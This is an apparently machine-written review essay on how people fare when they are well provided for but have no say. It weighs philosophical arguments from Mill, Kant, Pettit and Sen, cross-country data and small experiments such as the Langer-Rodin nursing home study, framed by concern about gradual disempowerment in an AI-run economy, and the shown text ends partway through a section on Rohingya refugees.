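# Material Abundance Without Agency: The Historical Record on Wellbeing

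## What it means to be provided for without having a say

Many people have lived on what others provided while having little or no part in the decisions that governed them. They include people in care homes or under legal guardians, citizens of oil monarchies, subjects of colonial administrations, and members of Indigenous peoples whom a state treated as its wards. Psychologists, economists, historians and philosophers have studied how such populations fared, mostly one population at a time. The question that connects these cases is how people fare when a provider feeds, houses, heals and entertains them well, and continues to do so, but they decide nothing of importance.

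Artificial intelligence has made the question pressing. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google DeepMind researchers, considers forecasts in which machines do most economic tasks and people no longer need to work, or no longer can. Such an economy could provide for everyone while people lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture, without any sudden takeover. This prospect is known as gradual disempowerment.

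### Provision and two kinds of agency

*Provision* means that someone else, such as a state, an institution or an AI-run economy, meets people's material needs. *Agency* means the power to make decisions that shape one's life, and it comes in two forms. *Personal control* is a person's power over their daily life, such as where they live, whom they see and how they spend the day. *Collective self-government* is a group's power over the rules and institutions it lives under, and a *political say* is one member's share in that power.

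Provision and agency need to be assessed separately. In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his 1984 Dewey Lectures, the economist Amartya Sen treats wellbeing and agency as two perspectives on a person, neither of which can be reduced to the other. The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin made a similar point about freedom in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969). He argued that someone may be right to give up freedom for justice or happiness, but that the gain is not freedom and the loss remains. So the benefits of a good clinic, however large, do not count as agency. Berlin also granted that people who are starving or ill can make little use of political rights and need food and medicine first.

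People can have control over their own lives without having a share in collective self-government. A foreigner who settles in a new country may choose her home, job, friends and religion and still have no vote on the laws she lives under. Berlin imagined a whole people in that position, ruled by a liberal-minded despot who allows them wide personal freedom but no part in governing. Who governs people is therefore a separate question from how far the government interferes with them.

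The reverse has happened too, at least on the account of the French liberal Benjamin Constant. Constant, in *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*, an early nineteenth-century lecture, described citizens who voted on war and peace and put their magistrates on trial, while the same community policed their private lives. Spartan magistrates took offence when a musician added a string to his lyre, and a young Spartan could not freely visit his bride. (Athens fits less well, as Constant admitted. He thought trade had given Athenians far more personal freedom.)

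Berlin counted only the obstacles that other people put in someone's way. Personal control is broader, since illness can take away control of the day as a locked door can, and nursing home residents often face both. Constant thought group size mattered because a citizen of Sparta or Rome could feel the influence of his vote, while a citizen of a large modern state almost never can. If he was right, self-government matters to most modern people mainly for what it lets the group obtain or prevent, and much less for the experience of taking part.

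### Why work is a separate matter

A retired teacher with a pension has given up work but kept both kinds of agency. She can still vote, and she probably has more control over her time than before. Constant's Athens is a harsher example. Its citizens did little work and had a large say in politics. Thousands of them could spend their days debating in the public square because slaves, who had no say, did most of the work.

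Work also provides things that have little to do with making decisions. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda, whose theory Chan and colleagues review, listed five besides pay: a structure for the day, social contact, status and identity, regular activity, and a purpose shared with others. People can lack any of these without having lost power over anything. When a population with neither work nor a vote does badly, an observer may therefore blame powerlessness for harm caused by the lack of work, or the reverse.

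People often lose their work and their say at the same time. An employer who dismisses someone takes away both the job and the choice of when to leave it. Chan and colleagues argue that this lack of choice is one major reason why unemployed people fare so much worse than people who retire voluntarily. Public debate also blurs the two losses. In a US poll they cite, 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity, but this doesn't show what those respondents would think of a society with plenty of jobs and no elections.

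### How researchers measure wellbeing

Whether a population counts as faring well depends partly on the measure of wellbeing. The table draws on definitions from Chan and colleagues and from the OECD (2025), whose guidelines many national statistics offices follow.

| Measure | What it captures | How researchers obtain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily feeling | Emotions over a short, recent period | People rate how they felt over the past day or less, with pleasant and unpleasant feelings rated separately |
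| Life satisfaction | A person's own rating of their life as a whole | A scale from 0 (not at all satisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied) |
| Sense of purpose | Whether the things a person does seem worthwhile and meaningful | Self-report scales |
| Mental health | Distress and disorder | Screening questionnaires, often covering the past two or four weeks, and clinical diagnoses |
| Physical health | Bodily functioning and disease | Health assessments and diagnoses |
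| Mortality and suicide | Deaths, and deaths by suicide | Death records |

Researchers usually measure sense of purpose as one part of *eudaimonia*, a broader notion of living well, and both the OECD and Chan and colleagues include autonomy in that notion. A population without agency will therefore tend to score low on a full eudaimonia scale almost by definition. Only the answers to the questions about purpose and meaning can show harm beyond the lack of agency itself.

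The measures can also disagree, and unemployment is a well-studied case. Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2010), in *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day*, asked people to go back through a day and rate how they had felt during each activity. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs and reported fewer positive feelings during similar activities. But once the researchers weighted each activity by the time it took, average feeling over the day was the same in both groups.

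Unemployed people can enjoy their days as much as employed people do, even if they enjoy leisure less, because they have more of it. Suppose an employed woman spends eight hours working, which she rates at 3, and eight hours at leisure, which she rates at 5, so her waking day averages 4. An unemployed man rates his leisure at only 4, but he has sixteen hours of it, so his day also averages 4. In British data from 2014 and 2015, Hoang and Knabe (2021), in *Time use, unemployment, and well-being*, found that employed people did rate working among their least enjoyable activities and spent a large share of their time on it. According to an explanation published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, most unemployed people seem able to enjoy their days, but suffer when someone asks them to reflect on their lives.

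Another weakness of life satisfaction as a measure is that people judge their circumstances against a standard that can change. Berlin described how people who cannot get what they want may train themselves to stop wanting it, which he called a form of sour grapes. A population might therefore report high satisfaction because it has given up hope of having a say, or because having a say really does not matter to it, and the score would be the same in either case.

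Death records do not depend on anyone's standards, but they combine the effects of provision and agency. Food and medicine keep people alive whoever controls them. A provider could lengthen most lives and lower the overall death rate even as suicide rose. This is a reason to look at suicide separately and to distrust any conclusion about a population based on a single measure.

### The comparison one would like to make

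Ideally, researchers would sort otherwise similar people into four groups, by how well someone provides for them and by whether they have a say. Present-day countries give a rough idea of who would be in each group.

| | With a say | Without a say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well provided for | Denmark | Nearly empty; Singapore and the United Arab Emirates come closest |
| Badly provided for | Ghana, Nepal | Sudan, Eritrea |

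The useful comparison is between the two groups in the top row, which are both well provided for but differ in whether they have a say. If well-provided people lose nothing by not deciding, the two groups should do equally well on every measure. The bottom row makes it possible to check whether provision changes how much a say matters. A large gap among the poor and a small one among the well-off would suggest that good provision partly makes up for not having a say. Comparing Denmark with Sudan doesn't help, because the two countries differ in both provision and say, and in much else.

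Many people have little or no say in how they are governed, but few autocracies provide well for their people. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, counts 74% of the world's population, about six billion people, as living in autocracies. Some of them still have a little influence, since 46% of the world's population live in autocracies that hold elections of some kind and 28% in "closed" ones. Among the twenty most efficient governments in BTI's *Global Findings* (2026), an assessment of developing and transition countries, only Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are autocracies. An older report by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found that every country it rated prosperous also ranked as free, except Singapore and Israel, and Nord and colleagues class Israel as a democracy.

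Political freedom and prosperity are less closely related than these lists suggest. *2026 Freedom and Prosperity Indexes* (Campomanes, Dannaoui-Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compares political freedom with a prosperity score built from income, health, education, environment, equality and the treatment of minorities. Across 171 countries the correlation is 0.557, so political freedom is associated with about 31% of the variation in prosperity (the correlation squared). Outside the OECD's mostly rich member countries, the correlation drops to 0.322 and the share to about 10%. Many countries are therefore freer or less free than their prosperity would suggest, though very few are both highly prosperous and closed to their citizens' influence. The correlation does not show whether freedom brings prosperity, prosperity brings freedom, or something else brings both.

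Countries are crude units for studying people who are provided for without having a say. Denmark is prosperous, but most Danes earn their living rather than being provided for. The closest national equivalent is the rentier state, which relies mainly on income from a resource such as oil and so needs little tax from its citizens. National scores also hide differences between groups within a country. A patient on a locked ward in Copenhagen lives in one of the world's most democratic countries but may not be able to choose when to go outside. Much of the useful evidence comes from groups like these patients, because they can be compared with people in the same society who do have a say.

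### What comes mixed in

Few historical cases fit cleanly in the top right of the grid, where people are well provided for but have no say. Most peoples who lost their self-government lost it by conquest, along with land and relatives. Their new rulers often despised them. Officials and missionaries suppressed their languages and ceremonies, and in many places took their children away to school. Rations were often short and housing poor, which puts these people in the bottom row of the grid, whatever their administrators claimed. Any of these harms could cause despair or early death even in people who had a full say over their affairs.

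Contempt is the hardest of these factors to separate from the lack of a say. *Paternalism* means deciding for people, without their consent, on the ground that it is good for them. Berlin, following Kant, objected that it treats people as material for a benevolent reformer to mould. If Berlin is right, contempt is part of paternalism, and a provider who decides everything and still respects people is close to a contradiction. Someone who thinks a ruler can do both will want to account for the effects of contempt before blaming the lack of a say. The evidence alone cannot settle this disagreement, and the answer affects how much we can learn about a courteous provider from a colonial case.

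*Selection effects* can also mislead observers, who mistake differences that existed between groups before the treatment for its result. People in nursing homes die sooner than people of the same age living at home, but many of them moved in because they were already frail. The same mistake can make provision look better than it is. Discontented people may emigrate from a comfortable autocracy, so surveys there reach those who mind it least. Early deaths distort results in a similar way. Chan and colleagues describe a study of retirement that found no group whose wellbeing fell permanently, but they point out that it included only people who had survived roughly eight years as retirees, which left out anyone who declined and died sooner.

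Random assignment removes selection effects, but researchers cannot randomly choose which peoples lose their parliaments. The usual substitute is a *natural experiment*, an event not arranged by researchers that changes only some people's circumstances, for reasons unrelated to how they would have fared anyway. When an owner closes a factory, healthy and sick workers both lose their jobs, so earlier poor health is a much weaker explanation for what happens to them afterwards. Lottery draws and changes in pension rules can serve the same purpose, but such events mostly change people's money and work. Natural experiments in self-government are much rarer, because governments do not distribute power at random, and a people that regains it may already have been better organised than its neighbours.

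## Arguments about whether good provision is enough

On the *sufficiency view*, people who have a generous and reliable provider lose little or nothing by not making their own decisions. Philosophers have argued about versions of this view for centuries, often by imagining a ruler who governs well and asks only for obedience. Those who reject it disagree about what the subjects lose. Some predict measurable harm, while others think the subjects would be worse off even if they were healthy, cheerful and unaware of any loss.

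### The good despot

It was a common saying in nineteenth-century Britain that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. John Stuart Mill attacked this saying in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He assumed, for the sake of argument, that the despot provided good laws, fair courts and light taxes, and put the best people in every important post. He noted that the monarch would need either to follow every branch of administration in every district, with only twenty-four hours in a day, or to have a rare gift for picking honest officials and people fit to supervise them. He then set that difficulty aside and asked what would become of the people under such a ruler.

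He answered that most people think hard about a question only if they expect to use the result. A despot's subjects can at most make suggestions, and only those with an established reputation can hope that anyone in power will hear theirs. Subjects therefore have no reason to learn about public affairs or train for offices they will never hold. He expected people to keep using their intelligence to run their families' lives, some scholars to go on with science, and officials to learn their trade. But he thought everyone except the officials would understand government about as well as people who have never handled a tool understand a craft.

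Mill thought people's feelings would shrink too, because action sustains them. People with nothing to do for their country stop caring about it and turn to their material interests and private amusements. Elsewhere in the chapter he described the opposite happening to English jurors and parish officers, who had to weigh interests other than their own and so came to see themselves as part of the public.

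Mill agreed that a despot could remove many of these evils by allowing a free press and local self-government, but he argued that a public with its own opinions would sooner or later oppose the ruler. The ruler would then have to give way and become a constitutional king, crush the opposition, or face a conflict he would eventually lose. Mill concluded that in a civilised country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because it saps the energy people need to resist. In his example, two generations of mild rule begun by the emperor Augustus left the Romans too weak to rebel against the hated Tiberius.

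Mill's historical evidence is thin. It consists mainly of Greece, Rome and a stereotype of stagnant "Oriental" peoples, and he did not consider other causes of decline. He also thought despotism legitimate over peoples he regarded as barbarians, provided that it improved them. His argument about motive is better, but it also counts against democracies. If people develop by doing public work, a citizen who votes every few years and never sits on a jury gains little. Mill accepted this, and wanted every citizen to hold some public function at least occasionally. His argument could hold even if the despot's subjects were happy, so a fair test would measure their initiative, knowledge of public affairs and concern for strangers as well as their life satisfaction.

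### Guardians and children

The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America* (1840), feared a government that would "degrade men without tormenting them". It would secure people's pleasures, foresee their needs, manage their main concerns and keep them in permanent childhood. It would rarely force anyone to do anything, but many small, uniform rules would constantly hold people back from acting.

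He did not think elections would prevent this. People would console themselves that they had chosen their own guardians, briefly leave their dependence to vote, and then return to it. He still thought an elected guardian far better than an unelected one, and less degrading to obey. But subjection in small matters, he argued, happens every day and gradually breaks people's habit of using their will, while obedience in great matters is required only rarely. If people could be free in one without being free in the other, he was inclined to think freedom "less necessary in great things than in little ones".

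Mill's argument therefore gives more reason than Tocqueville's to worry about the subjects of Berlin's liberal-minded despot, who run their own lives but take no part in governing. Tocqueville's gives more reason to worry about care home residents in a democracy who can't choose when they get up, eat or go outside, even if they all vote.

In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Immanuel Kant argued that nobody may compel another person to be happy according to someone else's idea of welfare. Under a paternal government, subjects must wait like children for the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy, and rely on him being kind enough to want it. Kant called this the greatest conceivable despotism, because it leaves the subjects with no rights. His objection does not depend on a prediction about wellbeing, so it applies even if the ruler judges well and the subjects are healthy and contented.

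Kant's objection is much stronger against paternalism than against the mere lack of a vote. He denied the vote to women, servants and labourers. He also held that a law is just if a whole people could agree to it, even if they would probably refuse when asked. A provider who supplied food and medicine under such laws, and left everyone to pursue happiness in their own way, might avoid much of his objection.

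### The kindly master

In *Capability and Freedom* (2001), the philosopher Philip Pettit imagines an oil-rich potentate who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his poor subjects. He gives them generous food centres, excellent foreign teachers and subsidised helicopters, and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals abroad. They may decline any of it, so he doesn't force his idea of happiness on them. Pettit still objects, because they have these choices only because the potentate currently feels like giving them.

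Pettit thinks this makes them unfree, and his argument builds on an older one about prisoners. If freedom meant getting what one wants, a prisoner could become free by learning to want to stay in jail. That seems absurd, so free people must be able to get whichever option they happen to prefer. Pettit applies the same reasoning to favour. Suppose a subject has offended the potentate and lost his benefits, but then learns to enjoy flattering him and gets them back. It would be just as absurd to say that learning to flatter had made him free. Free people must therefore be able to get what they prefer without depending on a powerful person's goodwill.

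Pettit calls the subjects' condition *domination*, which means living under someone's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not that person uses it. The usual example is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds the example of a colony that an empire neglects. The colony wins independence, and its new government passes more laws than the empire did. The people now face more interference but less domination, so they are freer if freedom means the absence of domination, but not if it means the absence of interference.

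Some critics reply that domination is only an obscure name for insecurity. They say the kindly master is objectionable only because he might become cruel. Pettit answers that improving the master's character or limiting his power would make cruelty less likely, but only limiting his power would make the slave freer. The dispute matters for the sufficiency view because an extremely reliable provider would satisfy the critics but not Pettit.

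A person can be unfree without being badly off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a slave who learns to manage his master's moods improves his wellbeing in some respects, yet he remains as unfree as before. Sen distinguishes wellbeing from agency because people have goals beyond their own good. In *The Standard of Living*, his 1985 Tanner Lectures, he gives the example of someone who dies fighting successfully for a cause. This person achieves a great deal as an agent without a corresponding gain in wellbeing. Conversely, a comfortable person may care more about the survival of her language than about her own comfort, and have no power to protect it.

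Suppose the woman's provider protects the language. Sen also separates achieving a goal from having the freedom to achieve it. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* sets out this distinction in a grid of four. The woman's wellbeing is high and her goal has been achieved, but she still lacks the freedom to bring it about. People who accept the sufficiency view disagree with Sen about whether that is a loss to her.

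### The case for sufficiency

Two major theories of wellbeing support the sufficiency view. According to *hedonism*, one of the two, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. If that is right, not having a say can harm people only by making them feel worse, which a good provider would notice and address.

According to *desire-satisfaction* theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. These theories support the sufficiency view only for people who don't want a say in how they are provided for. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines a desire as satisfied when the thing desired is actually the case, whether or not the person knows it or feels anything. So a woman who wants a real say, and wrongly believes that her vote counts, is worse off however cheerful she is. But a man who wants good schools and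 doesn't care who runs them can get everything he wants from a provider.

There are probably many people like him. Most citizens of democracies never stand for office or go to a council meeting, and they leave monetary policy and building codes to others without feeling wronged. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most people are already powerless.

A rough calculation supports Constant's point about how little one vote counts in a large state. Suppose a million other people (N) each choose between two candidates as if by tossing a coin. One more vote decides the result only if they tie, and the chance of that is roughly √(2/(πN)), or about 1 in 1,250. If each of them instead has a 51% chance of choosing one particular candidate, the chance of a tie falls far below one in a trillion. Someone who lost only her own vote would almost certainly get the same government as before.

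The philosopher G. A. Cohen's criticism of Sen, which Pettit discusses, also supports the view. Cohen argued that Sen overestimated "the place of freedom and activity in well-being". He held that people have access to whatever they actually have, however they came to have it. On this account, the potentate's hospitals do as much for his subjects as equally good hospitals they had voted for.

Pettit replies that people can benefit from power without using it. A government that fears the public's reaction will look after people who never attend a meeting, much as the right to sue protects people who never go to court. So people who don't care about taking part in government may still care about having power over it. And although one vote carries little weight, if a million people lost their votes together, the government would have much less reason to fear them.

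This answers the points about voting and indifference, but it implies that having a say matters mainly as protection. A defender of the sufficiency view can accept all of it and add that people would not need the protection if provision were secure. The argument then depends on whether provision can be secure when the people who receive it have no power.

### Wants that shrink

People who say they don't mind being left out of decisions may be showing the sour grapes that Berlin described. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), takes up the fable behind the phrase, in which a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster uses the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that people have fitted to what is available in this way. If satisfying wants is all that matters, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, even though he stopped wanting them only because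 he couldn't have them.

*The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, people unconsciously stop wanting what is out of reach because wanting it is uncomfortable. This distinguishes the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour from a Buddhist who deliberately works at wanting less. Elster raises two objections to judging policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. If wants adapted completely, every policy would satisfy them, so measuring satisfaction wouldn't help a ruler choose a policy. It also seems wrong to treat satisfying wants formed this way as good enough.

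Sen makes a similar point about the oppressed, who may not dare to desire what luckier people take for granted. His examples include exploited, overworked and ill people whom religion or propaganda has made content. But anyone can see what is wrong with their lives without asking them. The population that the sufficiency view describes is well fed and healthy, and may lack only a say in decisions. An observer who discounts these people's contentment because they have no say is assuming that lacking a say makes their lives worse, which is what she set out to prove.

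An observer who tells contented people that they are mistaken about their own good may be guilty of paternalism. Sen answers that being happy and valuing something are separate. A person can say without contradiction that she still values something she has learned to be happy without. An observer who goes by what she values, even when her mood suggests otherwise, is not being paternalist, because that would mean rejecting her own judgement.

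This argument works well for people who are content but report that they would value a say in decisions, but not for those who are content and report that they wouldn't. Discounting the second group's answer requires evidence of how they came to hold it. If their indifference is sour grapes, it should appear after people lose their say or give up hope of one, and fade when having one becomes possible. The sour-grapes explanation looks much weaker if people who have lived both with and without a say, and could choose either, remain indifferent.

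### The experience machine

The best-known test of hedonism, the view that only feelings matter, comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would believe the experiences were real. He expected readers to refuse to plug in, because people want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they were. If he was right, hedonism leaves out something that matters.

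Nozick's experience machine is a poor analogy for life under a good provider. The potentate's subjects have real friends and eat real meals, while Nozick's users keep a good deal of choice, since they come out every two years to choose their next experiences. A reader who refuses the machine may therefore be objecting to the illusion, and might accept a real life in which someone else made the decisions.

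The intuition against connecting may also reflect *status quo bias*, the tendency to prefer what one already has, since connecting means giving up one's current life. To test this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He told students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along, by mistake, and could now stay or disconnect. When told only that their real life was very different, 46% chose to stay, compared with 87% when told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail and half when told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

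If people refused the machine only because they care about reality, most of the students should have chosen to leave it regardless of what awaited them. If they cared only about pleasure, it is hard to see why so many would turn down Monaco. Attachment to the life they knew explains both results fairly well, but not completely, because about half of the first group left a familiar life for an unknown one. Those who stayed may also have been loyal to the people they knew there, which is a different motive from pleasure.

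The same bias probably affects surveys about political power. Danes who say they would never trade their vote for comfort and Emiratis who say they don't need a vote may both be defending what they are used to.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who reject the sufficiency view make at least one of three claims. The *psychological claim* is that lacking agency makes people feel or function worse even when their needs are met. Mill and Tocqueville both make it, but about different kinds of agency, so it could hold for personal control but not for a political say. The best evidence against it would be groups with similar provision but different amounts of agency that did equally well over many years. Researchers would have to measure more than mood, since the subjects of Mill's despot could be cheerful and still lack initiative. Evidence that the harm disappears once people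 have work, or once officials treat them with respect, would also count against the claim.

The *durability claim* is that provision does not last when those who receive it have no power to enforce it. It rests on Mill's principle that people's interests are safe from neglect only when they are able and disposed to stand up for them. A record of providers who kept providing for powerless people even when it became expensive would count against the claim. A ruler who is generous during an oil boom would be weak evidence, as would one who needs the people's labour or fears a revolt, since those people have some power. Elected governments cut services too, and a single case of provision lasting or failing could be luck, so the useful comparison is how often provision fails when recipients have a say and when they don't.

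The *intrinsic claim* is that lacking agency makes a life worse even if the person never feels it. Pettit's potentate and Nozick's machine both lend it intuitive support. Kant's objection to paternal rule doesn't depend on felt harm either, although he was writing more about rights than about how well a life goes. No survey of people who lack agency can settle the claim, because it is compatible with any answer they might give. If they turned out to be happy, healthy and indifferent to power, a defender would say that the claim is about exactly such people. Researchers could ask the public whether it agrees with the claim, but a majority can be wrong about what makes a life good, and De Brigard's results suggest that people's answers would partly reflect what they are used to.

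Experiments could still weaken the case for the intrinsic claim by showing where the intuitions behind it come from. If people stopped objecting to the kindly master once they were fully convinced that he would never change his mind, their objection would seem to have been a worry that his kindness might not last. Pettit's example would then give the intrinsic claim much less support.

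## Experiments that vary control or work while needs are met

A direct test of the psychological claim would give two groups the same food, shelter and care, but let only one group make decisions. A few experiments come close, most of them with a few dozen people or animals. The most famous result, that nursing home residents live longer if they have a plant to look after, depends on a calculation that the researchers later had to correct.

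### Two floors of a nursing home

In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that many nursing home residents decline partly because they have almost nothing to decide. They picked two floors of a home in Hamden, Connecticut, whose residents seemed similar, and chose at random which floor would get which treatment. At a meeting on the fourth floor, the home's administrator stressed that residents were responsible for themselves, and they got choices to make and a plant to look after. At a separate meeting on the second floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents, who also got plants, but the staff tended them.

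Over the next three weeks, the fourth-floor residents improved more than the others in alertness, active participation and general wellbeing. *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, an entry in the World Database of Happiness, reports how happy residents said they were in general, on an eight-point scale. The average rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. These changes differ by about half a point, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty. But the fourth floor was happier to begin with, and that initial difference makes up about two-fifths of the final gap. The averages also cover only 45 residents, about half of the sample.

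The treatment combined a speech, some choices and a plant, so the results can't show which of them mattered. There was also no third floor where the administrator gave no speech, so we can't tell whether having choices helped one floor or a reminder of dependence hurt the other. Residents who hear that the staff will take care of everything may conclude that they should stop trying, which could explain some of the gap. The comparison is still informative, because a provider who decides everything probably sends the same message.

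### The death rates

Rodin and Langer returned to the home eighteen months later and published the results in 1977. Nurses still rated the fourth-floor residents more highly. The study became famous for its finding that 7 of 47 residents in the responsibility group had died (15%), compared with 13 of 44 in the other group (30%). Rodin and Langer reported a z-score of 3.14 for this difference, meaning that it was 3.14 times its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. Researchers conventionally require a score of at least 1.96 to call a difference statistically significant. If the two death rates were really the same, a score at least this far from zero would occur in about one in 600 studies.

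In 1978 the journal printed a correction. Green (2014), a psychologist who looked it up, reports that the z-score fell to 1.74, which gives a probability of about 0.08. The writer Mike Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, quotes the correction as giving 1.73. According to the correction, the result was "only marginally significant" and should be interpreted more cautiously.

Anyone can check the corrected figure from the number of deaths. According to Green, Rodin and Langer first applied an arcsine transformation, which makes the chance variation in a proportion roughly independent of its size. This turns each death rate p into φ = 2 arcsin(√p), and the z-score is then

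z = (φ₂ − φ₁) / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of residents in the two groups. For 7 deaths among 47 people φ is 0.79, and for 13 among 44 it is 1.15. The difference is 0.357 and its standard error is 0.210, so z is 1.70. Rounding the death rates to 15% and 30% before the calculation gives 1.73, which probably accounts for the published correction. Green also ran a chi-square test, the more common way to compare two such groups, and got 2.84, where significance requires 3.84. None of these methods produces anything close to 3.14.

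The odds of dying were 2.4 times as high in the comparison group, but with so few deaths the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 6.7. The data fit a large benefit, no benefit or a slight harm, so Hall goes too far in concluding that the treatment had no true effect on mortality. If the two groups had died at the same rate, about ten people would have died in each. The finding amounts to about three fewer deaths than that in the treatment group and three more in the comparison group.

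Assigning each treatment to a single floor further weakens the evidence. Langer and Rodin did this because residents who shared a floor would have noticed that their neighbours were being treated differently. But Hall points out that the fitter residents may have lived on the higher floor, or that one floor may have had more sunshine or more diligent staff. The experiment could not separate the effects of any such difference from the effect of responsibility.

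The formula above also assumes that each resident's survival is independent of the others', which is doubtful for people who share nurses and infections. If only 2% of the variation in survival came from differences between floors, then with about 45 people on each floor, the variance of the comparison would grow by a factor of roughly 1 + 44 × 0.02, or 1.9. The z-score would fall from 1.70 to about 1.24, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in five. The true share could be smaller or much larger, and nobody can estimate it from a study with one floor per condition.

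Few later writers have taken the correction into account. According to the care-industry magazine McKnight's, the psychologist James Coyne found 848 citations of the plant study and only six of the erratum.

Other researchers have tested the same idea in small studies. George Banziger and Sharon Roush, in *Nursing Homes for the Birds* (1983), gave residents bird feeders to look after and reported that their wellbeing improved. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* compared 14 residents who heard a message about personal control, and got opportunities to exercise it, with 14 who heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. These studies make it more plausible that a little responsibility can improve old people's wellbeing, but they are far too small to establish whether it helps them live longer.

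### When the visits stopped

Another experiment separated having control over something pleasant from knowing when it would happen. The psychologist Richard Schulz, in *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged* (1976), randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups. Residents in the first group decided how often students visited them and for how long. Those in the second had no choice but knew the schedule in advance, those in the third got visits at unpredictable times, and those in the fourth got no visits.

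The residents who controlled the visits did better on measures of health, psychological state and activity than those with unpredictable visits or none. But the residents who only knew the schedule did about as well as those who set it. This makes it hard to credit control for the benefit, because people who control an event can usually predict it too. The fourth-floor residents in Connecticut may also have benefited partly from knowing what their days would hold. If the benefit came from predictability, a provider could produce it by keeping to a timetable, without giving people any choice.

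Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up the same residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the experiment, in *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions* (1978). They found no lasting benefit. The two groups that had gained from the experiment, the residents who controlled the visits and those who could predict them, declined sharply once the study ended, while the residents with unpredictable visits or no visits stayed fairly stable.

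The residents who had only known the schedule also declined, so the experiment does not establish that taking control away does more harm than never granting it. Both groups lost a dependable source of company, and either that or the loss of control could explain what happened. Each group also started with only about ten people, and some very old people will decline over three and a half years whatever researchers do.

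The Connecticut results seem to point the other way, because the benefits there apparently lasted eighteen months, possibly because nothing was taken away from the residents. The administrator had told them they were capable of running their own lives, and they could go on believing it after the researchers left, whereas Schulz's residents depended on students who stopped coming. But the evidence from Connecticut is weak, so there may be little difference to explain.

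Experiments with infants suggest that control has effects of its own. *Control, warning signals and distress in infancy* compared control with advance warning in 66 one-year-olds faced with something that might frighten them. Control made boys less fearful and made both sexes more likely to approach it. Warning made girls more fearful and didn't make either sex more likely to approach. In another experiment, with 120 infants aged six, nine or twelve months, control reduced crying and fussing only in the oldest. These results don't overturn Schulz's, because a warning about something frightening is different from a timetable of pleasant visits.

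### The same food with and without a lever

Researchers can control what an animal receives much more strictly than what a nursing home resident receives. For *Control and Early Socioemotional Development*, Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986) raised 20 infant rhesus monkeys in five groups of four, beginning in the second month of life. Two "master" groups had devices they could operate to get food, water and treats. Two "yoked" groups had the same devices, but theirs did nothing. Whenever a master monkey operated its device successfully, its group and a yoked group received the same thing at the same moment. The fifth group grew up in a standard laboratory cage, without the devices or the variety of rewards.

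This experiment is the cleanest match to the question of provision without agency, because the master and yoked monkeys received the same goods on the same schedule. When they were more than six months old, the masters showed less fear of a mechanical toy robot and explored an unfamiliar playroom more than the yoked monkeys did. The two groups reacted similarly to separation from their companions, except that the masters coped better when the situation gave them a chance to do something about it.

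On most measures the yoked monkeys did no worse than those in standard cages. Mineka and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to the benefits of having control rather than to harm from receiving things regardless of what one does. This matters for the sufficiency view because it suggests that provision did not harm the monkeys. But the standard-cage monkeys also had little control, so the comparison does not show how the yoked monkeys would have compared with monkeys raised in the wild. The result also does not support the expectation that more generous provision will make up for missing control, because the yoked monkeys got a greater variety of rewards than the standard-cage monkeys and were mostly no better off.

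A later experiment found a more limited benefit. Roma, Champoux and Suomi (2006), in *Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses*, gave 12 infant monkeys treats for twelve weeks. Some monkeys got treats when they pressed a lever, and the others got them regardless of what they did. At five months, the monkeys that had controlled their treats were more active and had a smaller rise in cortisol, a stress hormone, when they were alone in an unfamiliar place. The two groups did not differ significantly when companions were present. Company may have calmed the monkeys that had not had control. If so, friendships might protect people in the same way. But with only 12 animals, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the groups.

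All of these monkeys were infants, and learning early that one's actions have effects may matter more than having control later. An adult who already knows how to run her own life may keep her confidence for years under a provider who decides everything, though she may also resent the arrangement far more than an infant monkey could.

### Work and cash in a refugee camp

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest of these experiments, which varied work among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, most of whom had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar in 2017. The refugees lived on rations, could not legally take formal jobs and faced strict limits on leaving the camps. At the start, 78% of participants screened positive for depression.

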